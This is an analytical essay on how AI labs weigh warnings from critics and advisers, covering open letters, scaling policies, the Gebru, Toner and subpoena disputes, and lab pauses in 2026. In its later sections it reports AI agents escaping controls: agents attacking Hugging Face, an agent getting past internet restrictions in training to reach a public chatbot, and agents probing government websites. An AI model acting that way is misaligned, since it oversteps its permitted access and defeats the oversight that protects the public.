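Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made it harder to call the worry a fringe belief, and may have helped persuade governments to take it seriously. But it did not ask the labs to do anything, so no one can confidently attribute any change in their practice to it.

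The March 2024 letter on legal protection for independent testers made a specific request that would not have delayed a model or required a company to open its records. But a year later, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* still found restrictive terms of service on many prominent tools.

More than 1,100 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. That is about three times the number of full-time safety staff Glass.ai counted at four labs that spring, so support for the letter probably extended well beyond the safety teams. The signatories wanted it to be possible to control the pace of frontier development. This was a weaker demand than an immediate slowdown, and easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse. The Hugging Face attack had changed the debate by the time Dario Amodei published his essay in September. The letter may have shown executives that their staff would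 support them if they spoke up.

The table compares the four letters with the two proposals.

| Proposal | Who backed it | What they asked | Cost to labs | Endorsement by labs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policies, 2023 | ARC Evals | Set capability thresholds and say what precautions follow | Low at first, potentially very high later | Anthropic first, then most leading labs | Labs published frameworks and tightened some precautions; Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause |
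| Monitorability paper, 2025 | 41 researchers inside and outside labs | Consider, measure and report effects on monitorability | Low for reporting; higher if it limits a model's design | Senior lab staff were authors; OpenAI cited it | OpenAI reported more, but its models became harder to monitor |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including eminent AI researchers | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Very high and immediate | None of the leading labs | No lab paused |
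| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | None | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | No clear change in lab practice |
| Letter on independent testing, March 2024 | More than 100 researchers | Protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and bans | Little money, but some loss of control | No joint endorsement | Many restrictive terms remained in 2025 |
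| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,100 lab employees | Make it possible to pace development | Low until someone actually slows down | OpenAI and Anthropic | Executives later called for pacing, but after a serious incident |

### Eminent names or easy requests?

Proposals backed by the same people did not fare equally well, which suggests that the signatories' eminence did not decide the outcome. Bengio, one of the most respected computer scientists in the world, signed the pause letter, and the labs ignored its request. He also signed the extinction statement, as did the labs' leaders, and was an author of the monitorability paper, which OpenAI cited when it explained its training of gpt-oss. His standing hardly changed in those two years, but the requests were very different.

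Eminence may still matter. Executives might not have signed a statement about extinction if the other signatories had been obscure, and journalists would probably have ignored it. The proposals in the table also all became well known, partly because of who backed them. Unknown researchers may have made requests that were just as easy to grant but that no lab read. A famous name may draw attention to a proposal without winning agreement, as with the internet engineers whom Simcoe and Waguespack studied.

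The labs' responses fit what each proposal required of them better than they fit the reputation of its supporters. The labs refused the one request that would have halted their main business at once, while their leaders readily signed a statement that required nothing of them. They accepted responsible scaling policies when the demanding obligations still lay in the future. The letter on independent testing asked for little money or delay, but a company that protects uninvited testers gives up control over who examines its products, and it may face embarrassing findings from people who have signed no agreement. The labs have also guarded that control in their contracts with invited evaluators. Losing control of what outsiders can find and publish may matter more to a lab than the price of the work.

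Labs do not seem more willing to agree to a request when it is precise. The pause letter specified how long a pause should last and which model systems should not exceed, and the letter on testing specified the protections researchers wanted. Both were more precise than the extinction statement, which the labs' leaders signed. Precision mainly makes it possible to tell afterwards whether a lab has complied. It was clear that no lab had paused in 2023, whereas OpenAI and its critics can still argue about whether the company properly considered monitorability when it designed Astra.

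The proposals also differ in who wrote them. The monitorability paper had authors at the labs, and Anthropic already knew ARC Evals when it adopted the idea of a scaling policy. The pause letter and the letter on testing came largely from outside the labs. Insiders can tell outsiders which requests a lab will accept, so their involvement may lead to less demanding requests as well as a friendlier reception. Six cases are too few to separate these effects. A lab whose own staff helped write a proposal may also have been planning to follow it anyway.

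A proposal that OpenAI published later in November 2026 would be a more demanding test, because it combines senior support with a precise and potentially expensive request. Pachocki released perplexity figures, which measure how well OpenAI's models predict text, and suggested that labs agree on limits based on this and other measurements. Labs would not go past a limit until they reached a definite monitoring milestone, such as finding a successor to reading the chain of thought, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This went further than his earlier request that labs consider monitorability.

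OpenAI published the figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Kokotajlo, a frequent critic of the company, thanked it and said Anthropic had disclosed less. Mowshowitz also saw problems with the measure. Perplexity captures only the first stage of training, and scores from different labs are hard to compare because the labs divide text into units differently. A lab could therefore dispute whether it had reached a limit.

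Stopping at such a limit would be a much bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than publishing a graph, and OpenAI did not promise to stop alone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open models would accept a shared limit. A shared limit would probably require labs to notify each other and avoid sudden jumps in capability, the two measures that experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2023 were least enthusiastic about.

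## When companies dispute, punish or ignore the critic

A company that does not want to follow a critic's advice can dispute the evidence, as Amazon did when it attacked the audit of Rekognition, or suggest that the critic serves a competitor or a cause. It can also punish the critic through dismissal, legal demands or complaints to an employer, or ignore the critic. A good reputation helps most in a dispute over evidence, because other specialists can defend the work, but it does not cover legal bills or force a company to respond.

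### Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, later co-led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in parts of its search results. Google's managers rejected the paper. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on reducing some of the problems it described (Fortune, 2020). Gebru called the review process opaque and irregular.

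The two sides disagree about how Gebru left that December. She says Google fired her for an internal email in which she accused it of "silencing marginalised voices". Google said she had resigned and that the email was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as DIGIT reported. In the email, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces, Gebru told colleagues that writing more documents would only tire them out, and suggested thinking about what pressure could come from outside the company. Google defended its handling of the paper on grounds of quality and its handling of her departure on grounds of conduct, while Gebru's supporters saw both as censorship.

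Gebru's reputation brought her wide support. Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru* reported that 2,060 Google employees and 2,658 academics and other outsiders had signed an open letter. They included researchers at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, according to BBC's *Thousands more back Dr Timnit Gebru over Google 'sacking'*. The signatories called her departure "an act of retaliation" and asked senior managers to explain to her team why they had rejected the paper, Allyn (2020) reported. They also demanded a commitment to academic freedom.

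Google did not reinstate Gebru, but in February 2021 it promised new procedures for reviewing research and handling sensitive departures. That same month it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, saying she had broken its security rules. The protest therefore probably influenced Google's procedures, but it did not reverse the decision about Gebru or protect Mitchell. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models, partly because of the dispute.

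### A director criticises her own company

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had formal power over OpenAI that outside critics lack, because she sat on the board that could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper about costly signals, which are words or actions that make a promise believable because whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. One example compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. Toner and her co-authors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the hasty competition that followed the launch of ChatGPT.

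The New York Times reported that Altman criticised the paper and told colleagues it could harm OpenAI because criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. He then tried to have Toner removed from the board. She said in 2024 that tensions reached a crisis point after the paper, but that the directors had already distrusted Altman for years. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that he always had an innocuous explanation for whatever worried the board, but that the four directors who dismissed him eventually concluded they could not believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

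Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned after the staff revolt that November. She also said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

Altman had a reasonable point, since companies normally expect a director to raise complaints in the boardroom before praising a competitor in print. But OpenAI's board was then responsible for a non-profit mission, and a director might think that candour about safety served that mission. If Toner's account is right, the paper cannot have been the only cause of the conflict. The case shows that respect among policy researchers did little to help her once Altman had the support of the people who built and funded OpenAI's models.

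### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI used the lawsuit to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to non-profits that had criticised the same plan. One was Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

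OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company used subpoenas because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or directing Encode. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts once a third party gets involved in a lawsuit. He also said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the delivery firm had phoned Calvin beforehand.

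Kwon published the full list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces. Several concerned only Musk, his companies or his bid for OpenAI. Others went much further:

- the names of all Encode's funders, with the date and amount of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

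Calvin said that Encode had no money from Musk and had never spoken to him. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while lawmakers were still debating SB 53. Kwon replied that "all" is standard wording that lawyers on each side then negotiate down, and that OpenAI had never opposed the bill. Calvin also disputes the claim about the bill, because OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements.

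Encode's brief cannot explain the other subpoenas. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, pointed out that three of the other recipients had filed no brief in the case. All three had opposed the restructuring. Kwon said their campaigns raised the same question about funding. He also described one of them, the Midas Project, as newly formed, but its founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it was 19 months old and had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's xAI (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*).

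In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) reports that at least seven non-profits said they had received subpoenas. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it hard to see how the subpoenaed information would be relevant to the lawsuit. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the recipients' legal fees.

OpenAI seems to have learned very little from its requests for evidence. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in late August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's bid and any role Meta had played in it. The judge had remarked on how much OpenAI was seeking. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, and Kwon said in October that the period for collecting evidence had closed.

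The legal demands still burdened the recipients. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, could not find an insurer willing to cover the organization, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI also demanded documents from him that included confidential conversations with its former employees, and the demand alone could make such people more cautious about talking to a critic.

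Many specialists took the critics' side. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked why an unrelated lawsuit required Calvin's private messages about a whistleblower bill. OpenAI did not apologise. In 2024, by contrast, it quickly gave up its restrictive exit agreements. Those agreements affected its own staff, while the subpoenas affected people it did not need to keep.

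Journalist Timothy Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That plausibly explains the original wording, but Kwon defended the requests after seeing the objections. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which had become law a few weeks earlier.

### Quieter pressure, and silence

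A company can also put pressure on critics without going to court. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that several people at think tanks had told him that if Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, disliked the implications of their work, their bosses might hear about it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes the passage. Adler's sources are anonymous, so the claim is hard to check, but private complaints would leave little evidence. Employees face the more direct risk of dismissal, although OpenAI denies that it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for their views.

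Ignoring a critic takes even less effort than disputing or punishing one. The San Francisco Foundation, another of the non-profits that received a subpoena, had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring. Judith Bell, a senior officer of the foundation, said they did not answer its questions. Amazon published its objections to the audit of Rekognition, so eminent researchers could respond to them one by one. Researchers can't do that when a company gives no reasons. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company disagreed with the criticism, accepted it privately or never read it.

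### Respected by whom?

People who cannot judge a researcher's work themselves rely on indirect signs, such as where it appeared, who employs the researcher and what trusted colleagues think. These signs differ between professions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a safety field with its own funders, training programmes and places to publish, where a researcher can become well known without scientists outside it noticing.

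David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered people who worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of them to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Many safety researchers post their findings first on LessWrong, where Krueger has written that some users make unsupported claims that lead established academics to think them ignorant and overconfident. A widely praised post could therefore raise its author's standing with a lab's safety team but lower it with an engineer elsewhere in the lab.

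Some of the distrust comes from experience. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability do not engage with mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. The newcomers have a reason to avoid those conferences, since even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers in general also publish before peer review. But a safety researcher who shows work mainly to people with the same concerns misses objections that a sceptical engineer would raise.

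Safety researchers often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the labs, and many of their organisations depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, which makes the publication's criticism of the field more credible.) These ties help a lab's safety staff to trust an outsider, but they may lead an official to suspect that the outsider's conclusions were decided in advance.

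In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that safety organisations employed smart people who did good technical work, but that having a narrow range of opinion and too little humility about their biases "taints their technical work". His colleague David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. An evaluator who earns Anthropic's trust may therefore lose credibility with officials who share Sacks's view.

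Opinion can differ as sharply within a single company. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in the same month that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take extinction from AI seriously. If he was right, most of the staff would have cared little about the critics whom OpenAI's safety researchers most admired. His remark is one person's impression, and it predates the attack on Hugging Face and the lab employees' letter on pacing. The gap with universities may also be narrowing. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

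### Eminent scientists who disagree

Reputation is a poor guide when the most respected researchers disagree. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated and has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. An executive who wants to dismiss Bengio's warnings can cite someone equally eminent. The executive might sincerely find LeCun more convincing, or might prefer him because accepting his view would require fewer changes at the company. Outsiders would see the same behaviour either way.

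Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares some of LeCun's doubts about language models but concludes that companies should put less effort into general-purpose systems and more into tools designed for particular problems. He also supports regulation and criticised OpenAI's subpoenas. A lab cannot easily use Marcus to reassure the public, because he says its main product is unreliable. It can respond by pointing to how much its models have improved since he began making that argument. This improvement is stronger evidence against a prediction that progress would stall than against a complaint that the models still make serious mistakes.

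LeCun's dissent therefore weakens the case for costly precautions against an AI takeover, while Marcus's strengthens the case for oversight of products people already use. A company that groups LeCun and Marcus as "sceptics", or Marcus and Bengio as "critics", has not yet understood what any of them recommends.

A lab that rejects one respected researcher's advice may be following another's, because researchers who agree about the dangers of AI still disagree about what to do. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and related funders.

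### How critics lose credibility

Critics can damage their own standing by claiming more than they have shown. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They thought confirmation bias had misled the ape researchers, and worried that people already convinced of the danger from AI might likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. They also noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. According to the Vox reporter Sigal Samuel, they wanted stricter standards because they took the risk seriously.

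An online critic suggested that Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models, kept altering its experiments until the results looked frightening and then published them. The critic listed Palisade's work from before 2025, such as removing the safeguards from freely available models, and argued that the common theme was alarm.

A Palisade staff member replied that the group published what was interesting or surprising, and would have published a finding that weakened its own case. It looked for behaviour that current models could show, that mattered to its account of how AI might take control, and that would make an impression on non-experts. The staff member cited a demonstration in which people watch a model solve a cipher, which tends to astonish them more than scare them. The staff member also accepted much of the criticism of the early work and said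 that Palisade was moving away from "scary demos".

The reply answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of selective reporting. A group that tries many set-ups and reports only the most striking one may prove that a model can misbehave, but readers learn almost nothing about how often it does. A lab's engineers will notice this, since they see the model behave normally every day. Publishing the failed attempts too would make a demonstration less dramatic but more useful to them.

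It is harder to say when a warning has failed. The pause letter of 2023 did not predict a disaster by a particular date, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens. Some people still count it against the signers that no catastrophe followed when the labs ignored the letter. Critics risk their reputations more when they give a date or say that a certain model is too dangerous to release, but vague warnings give others little reason to trust the next one. Even a correct warning can make people trust an honest adviser less, as in Morris's model.

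### When discounting a critic is reasonable

A company has good reason to give a critic less weight if the critic's earlier claims failed when others tested them, if the subject lies outside the critic's expertise, or if the critic would gain from the advice and has hidden this. Belonging to a close community is a weaker reason, although ten members who agree may not have reached their views independently. A critic's opinion is very poor evidence of a hidden sponsor if most specialists share it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most of the safety community doubted OpenAI's restructuring, so Encode did not need Musk's encouragement to oppose it.

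Even when a lab has good reason to discount a critic's warning, it should rarely ignore the warning completely. In the earlier example of two reviewers, a warning from the careless one still raised the chance of a serious flaw from 10 to 18 per cent. Suppose a lab can run a check that would certainly find the flaw and let the lab avoid all the harm. After the careless reviewer's warning, the check is worth running if the harm would exceed about 5.5 times the cost of the check. After the careful reviewer's warning, the threshold is only about 1.6 times. A critic's poor record is therefore a reason to spend less on checking the claim. If a lab can repeat the critic's test in an afternoon, it has little excuse for arguing about motives first.

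## When competition, incidents or law decide instead

A lab can believe a warning and still not act on it, because acting may cost too much. A simple rule combines the two considerations. A lab acts when

(believed chance of the flaw × harm avoided) + penalty for ignoring the adviser > cost of acting

The penalty is reputational. It covers the respect, recruits or customers the lab expects to lose if people learn that it ignored the adviser.

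Suppose, for illustration, that fixing a flaw would avoid harm of 10. After a warning from reviewer A, the careful one in the earlier example, the lab thinks a flaw is 64 per cent likely, so it expects a fix to avoid harm of 6.4. It makes a fix that costs 3. It makes one that costs 8 only if ignoring A carries a penalty above 1.6. After a warning from reviewer B, the lab thinks a flaw is only 18 per cent likely, so it expects a fix to avoid harm of 1.8 and doesn't make even the one that costs 3. The table adds other situations.

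| Situation | Benefit of acting | Makes a fix costing 3? | Makes a fix costing 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warns | 6.4 | Yes | No |
| B warns | 1.8 | No | No |
| A warns, and ignoring A carries a penalty of 2 | 8.4 | Yes | Yes |
| A warns, but competitors would cause 60% of the harm anyway | 2.6 | No | No |
| An incident proves the flaw | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B warns, and the law fines the lab 2 for ignoring any reviewer | 3.8 | Yes | No |

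A good reputation can help an adviser both by making the lab believe a warning and by making the warning embarrassing to ignore. But for belief alone to justify the fix costing 8, a reviewer who catches as many flaws as A would have to wrongly flag only about 2 per cent of sound systems, compared with A's 5 per cent. If a fix costs more than 10, belief alone would not justify it even if the lab were certain the system was flawed.

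The rule treats a lab as one person, although the engineer who believes a warning and the executive who pays for the fix may disagree. It leaves out cheaper options, such as investigating further, and doesn't specify whether the lab counts harm to other people or only to itself. It also treats belief and cost as independent, but people may talk themselves out of believing a warning that would be expensive to act on. Almost any decision can be made to fit the rule afterwards, so it is better used to ask which quantity changed.

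### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

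Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Under the rule, a lab that pauses alone bears the full burden of pausing but avoids little of the harm. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

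Anthropic (2026) also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped governments would help by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, because some safeguards would be too hard for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

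The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

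None of these reasons concerns the quality or reputation of outside advisers. METR's predecessor had inspired the policy, but METR's standing with Anthropic did not keep the pledge in place once the company expected it to become burdensome.

The pledge had also been weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy still promises a delay in two situations, which are the ones where a delay would disadvantage Anthropic least. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay highly capable models until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until it can too.

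### What the critics objected to

Futurism called the competitive argument a "spurious justification" and pointed to the timing. On the day Anthropic published the policy, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut the company off unless it loosened its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not when to stop training, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to pressure.

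Zvi Mowshowitz was more concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but wrote that it had broken promises people relied on and made future coordination between labs and governments harder. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned earlier in the year, partly because of changes to the company's safety policy.

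Williams and Freund objected to Anthropic dropping its old pledge. Under the pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to the company's reputation, because it would have visibly broken its word. They expected a much weaker reaction if Anthropic published a report admitting that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. By dropping the pledge, Anthropic reduced the damage its reputation would suffer if it later ignored a warning, whoever gave it.

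They nevertheless came to favour the new policy more as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. The rule leaves out this link between what a company believes and what that belief would force it to give up. Specialists who respected one another disagreed about whether the change was bad, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to go ahead.

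In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, so the pressure to meet them comes mainly from the embarrassment of missing one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for content about biological weapons. Anthropic chose this goal partly because it seemed achievable, though public goals may motivate staff.

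### The outside review that remained

The new policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerating research. Anthropic's executives, board or oversight trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The company had said it would work towards regular outside reviews anyway, and METR reviewed its reports before the policy required it. In November 2026, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic agreed, the policy would require outside review of any significantly redacted report.

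Anthropic requires its reviewers to be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities and to have "reputational and other incentives" to be candid. Their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships there.

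Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticise the company freely. Anthropic wants the public and its own staff to take their judgement seriously. But its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision, and the policy does not require them to wait for the review. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the section on external review.

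### OpenAI stops training after incidents

OpenAI paused twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing its development of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

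OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions during a training task in September and reached a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused after its own systems had misbehaved.

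METR, a respected outside group, had already warned of something similar, reporting that the labs' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Inside OpenAI, two employees had warned about poor monitoring. OpenAI is not known to have paused anything in response. The comparison is imperfect because METR had not asked for a pause, but METR's standing was about the same before and after July. The attack was new, and after it OpenAI could no longer doubt that its agents might escape a test.

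The timing also makes it unlikely that METR's investigation of the attack caused the August pause. METR published its findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, although its investigators might have told OpenAI something earlier. The incident and the evidence about Astra's abilities are enough to explain why OpenAI stopped when it did.

Earlier advice may have had more influence on what OpenAI did during the pause. A company can learn from an incident that something is wrong without learning how to fix it. OpenAI said it would secure its research environments, expand its chain-of-thought monitoring and do more alignment research. Researchers inside and outside the labs had already recommended such monitoring, so OpenAI did not have to invent a response in a hurry. It might have chosen monitoring even without outsiders' advice.

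Public warnings may also have made OpenAI more willing to consider a longer slowdown. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that this followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, as well as the security incidents. These pressures occurred at the same time, so nobody can measure the effect of each. The former researchers also had much more evidence to point to after July.

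Competition still limited what OpenAI would do alone. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards, and called for shared ones.

### A delay without an incident

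Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is a more plausible example of reputation influencing a decision. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

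Anthropic was then losing the support of many safety researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent ones had broken with the company in recent months. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

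In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how such opinions could affect a lab through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, every lab that competes for safety-minded researchers has a reason to want their approval. But he is defending his company's strategy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates might name a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

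The delay probably had several causes. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in the preceding months, so the shift had begun before the coalition's statement. OpenAI's incidents had alarmed the industry, and METR had just published its finding about Anthropic's threshold. Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

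His other proposals show more clearly how competition limits what a lab will do alone. He suggested that the law should require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. A wait that binds every lab puts each at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors have to wait too.

### Who controls OpenAI?

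Law had a more direct effect on OpenAI's structure. A non-profit had controlled the company since its early years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a public purpose. The non-profit would have received shares in the new company but lost control.

Highly respected critics opposed OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the company. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that the company had pointed to the non-profit's control when recruiting people like them. Later that month, more than 30 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several former OpenAI employees, published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against the plan. About two weeks later, on 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

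The signatories addressed their letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and could have gone to court to stop the change. Altman said OpenAI had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court in Musk's case in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, so the letter did not prompt her review. The legal power of the two attorneys general is the most likely reason for the reversal.

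The critics may still have helped. Former employees could explain from experience why the non-profit's control mattered, and eminent signatories made it harder for OpenAI to portray the opposition as Musk's campaign. Officials deciding whether to confront a powerful company might also be reassured that respected specialists share their concerns. Reputation would then affect the company through officials it has to obey. The case cannot show how much this support mattered, because no comparable company faced the same officials without the letter.

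OpenAI also gave the critics only part of what they wanted. It kept the non-profit in charge but still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. When the two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, they obtained further commitments, including that the non-profit's safety committee could halt the release of a model. Outside researchers had recommended many such checks over the years, but the attorneys general could enforce these commitments.

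### When review becomes compulsory

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Until then, outsiders generally need a lab's invitation to examine its records, and a good reputation helps them get one. Once audits are mandatory, the lab will have to let somebody in, and reputation will matter more for who gets the job and whether people believe the result.

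In the illustrative rule, a legal penalty, unlike a reputational one, does not depend on how much people admire the adviser. With a fine of 2 for ignoring any reviewer, the lab makes the fix costing 3 even when the warning comes from B. But B is wrong in 82 per cent of such warnings, so the law would lead labs to make many unnecessary fixes. A government that gives auditors this much power therefore has a strong reason to choose competent ones.

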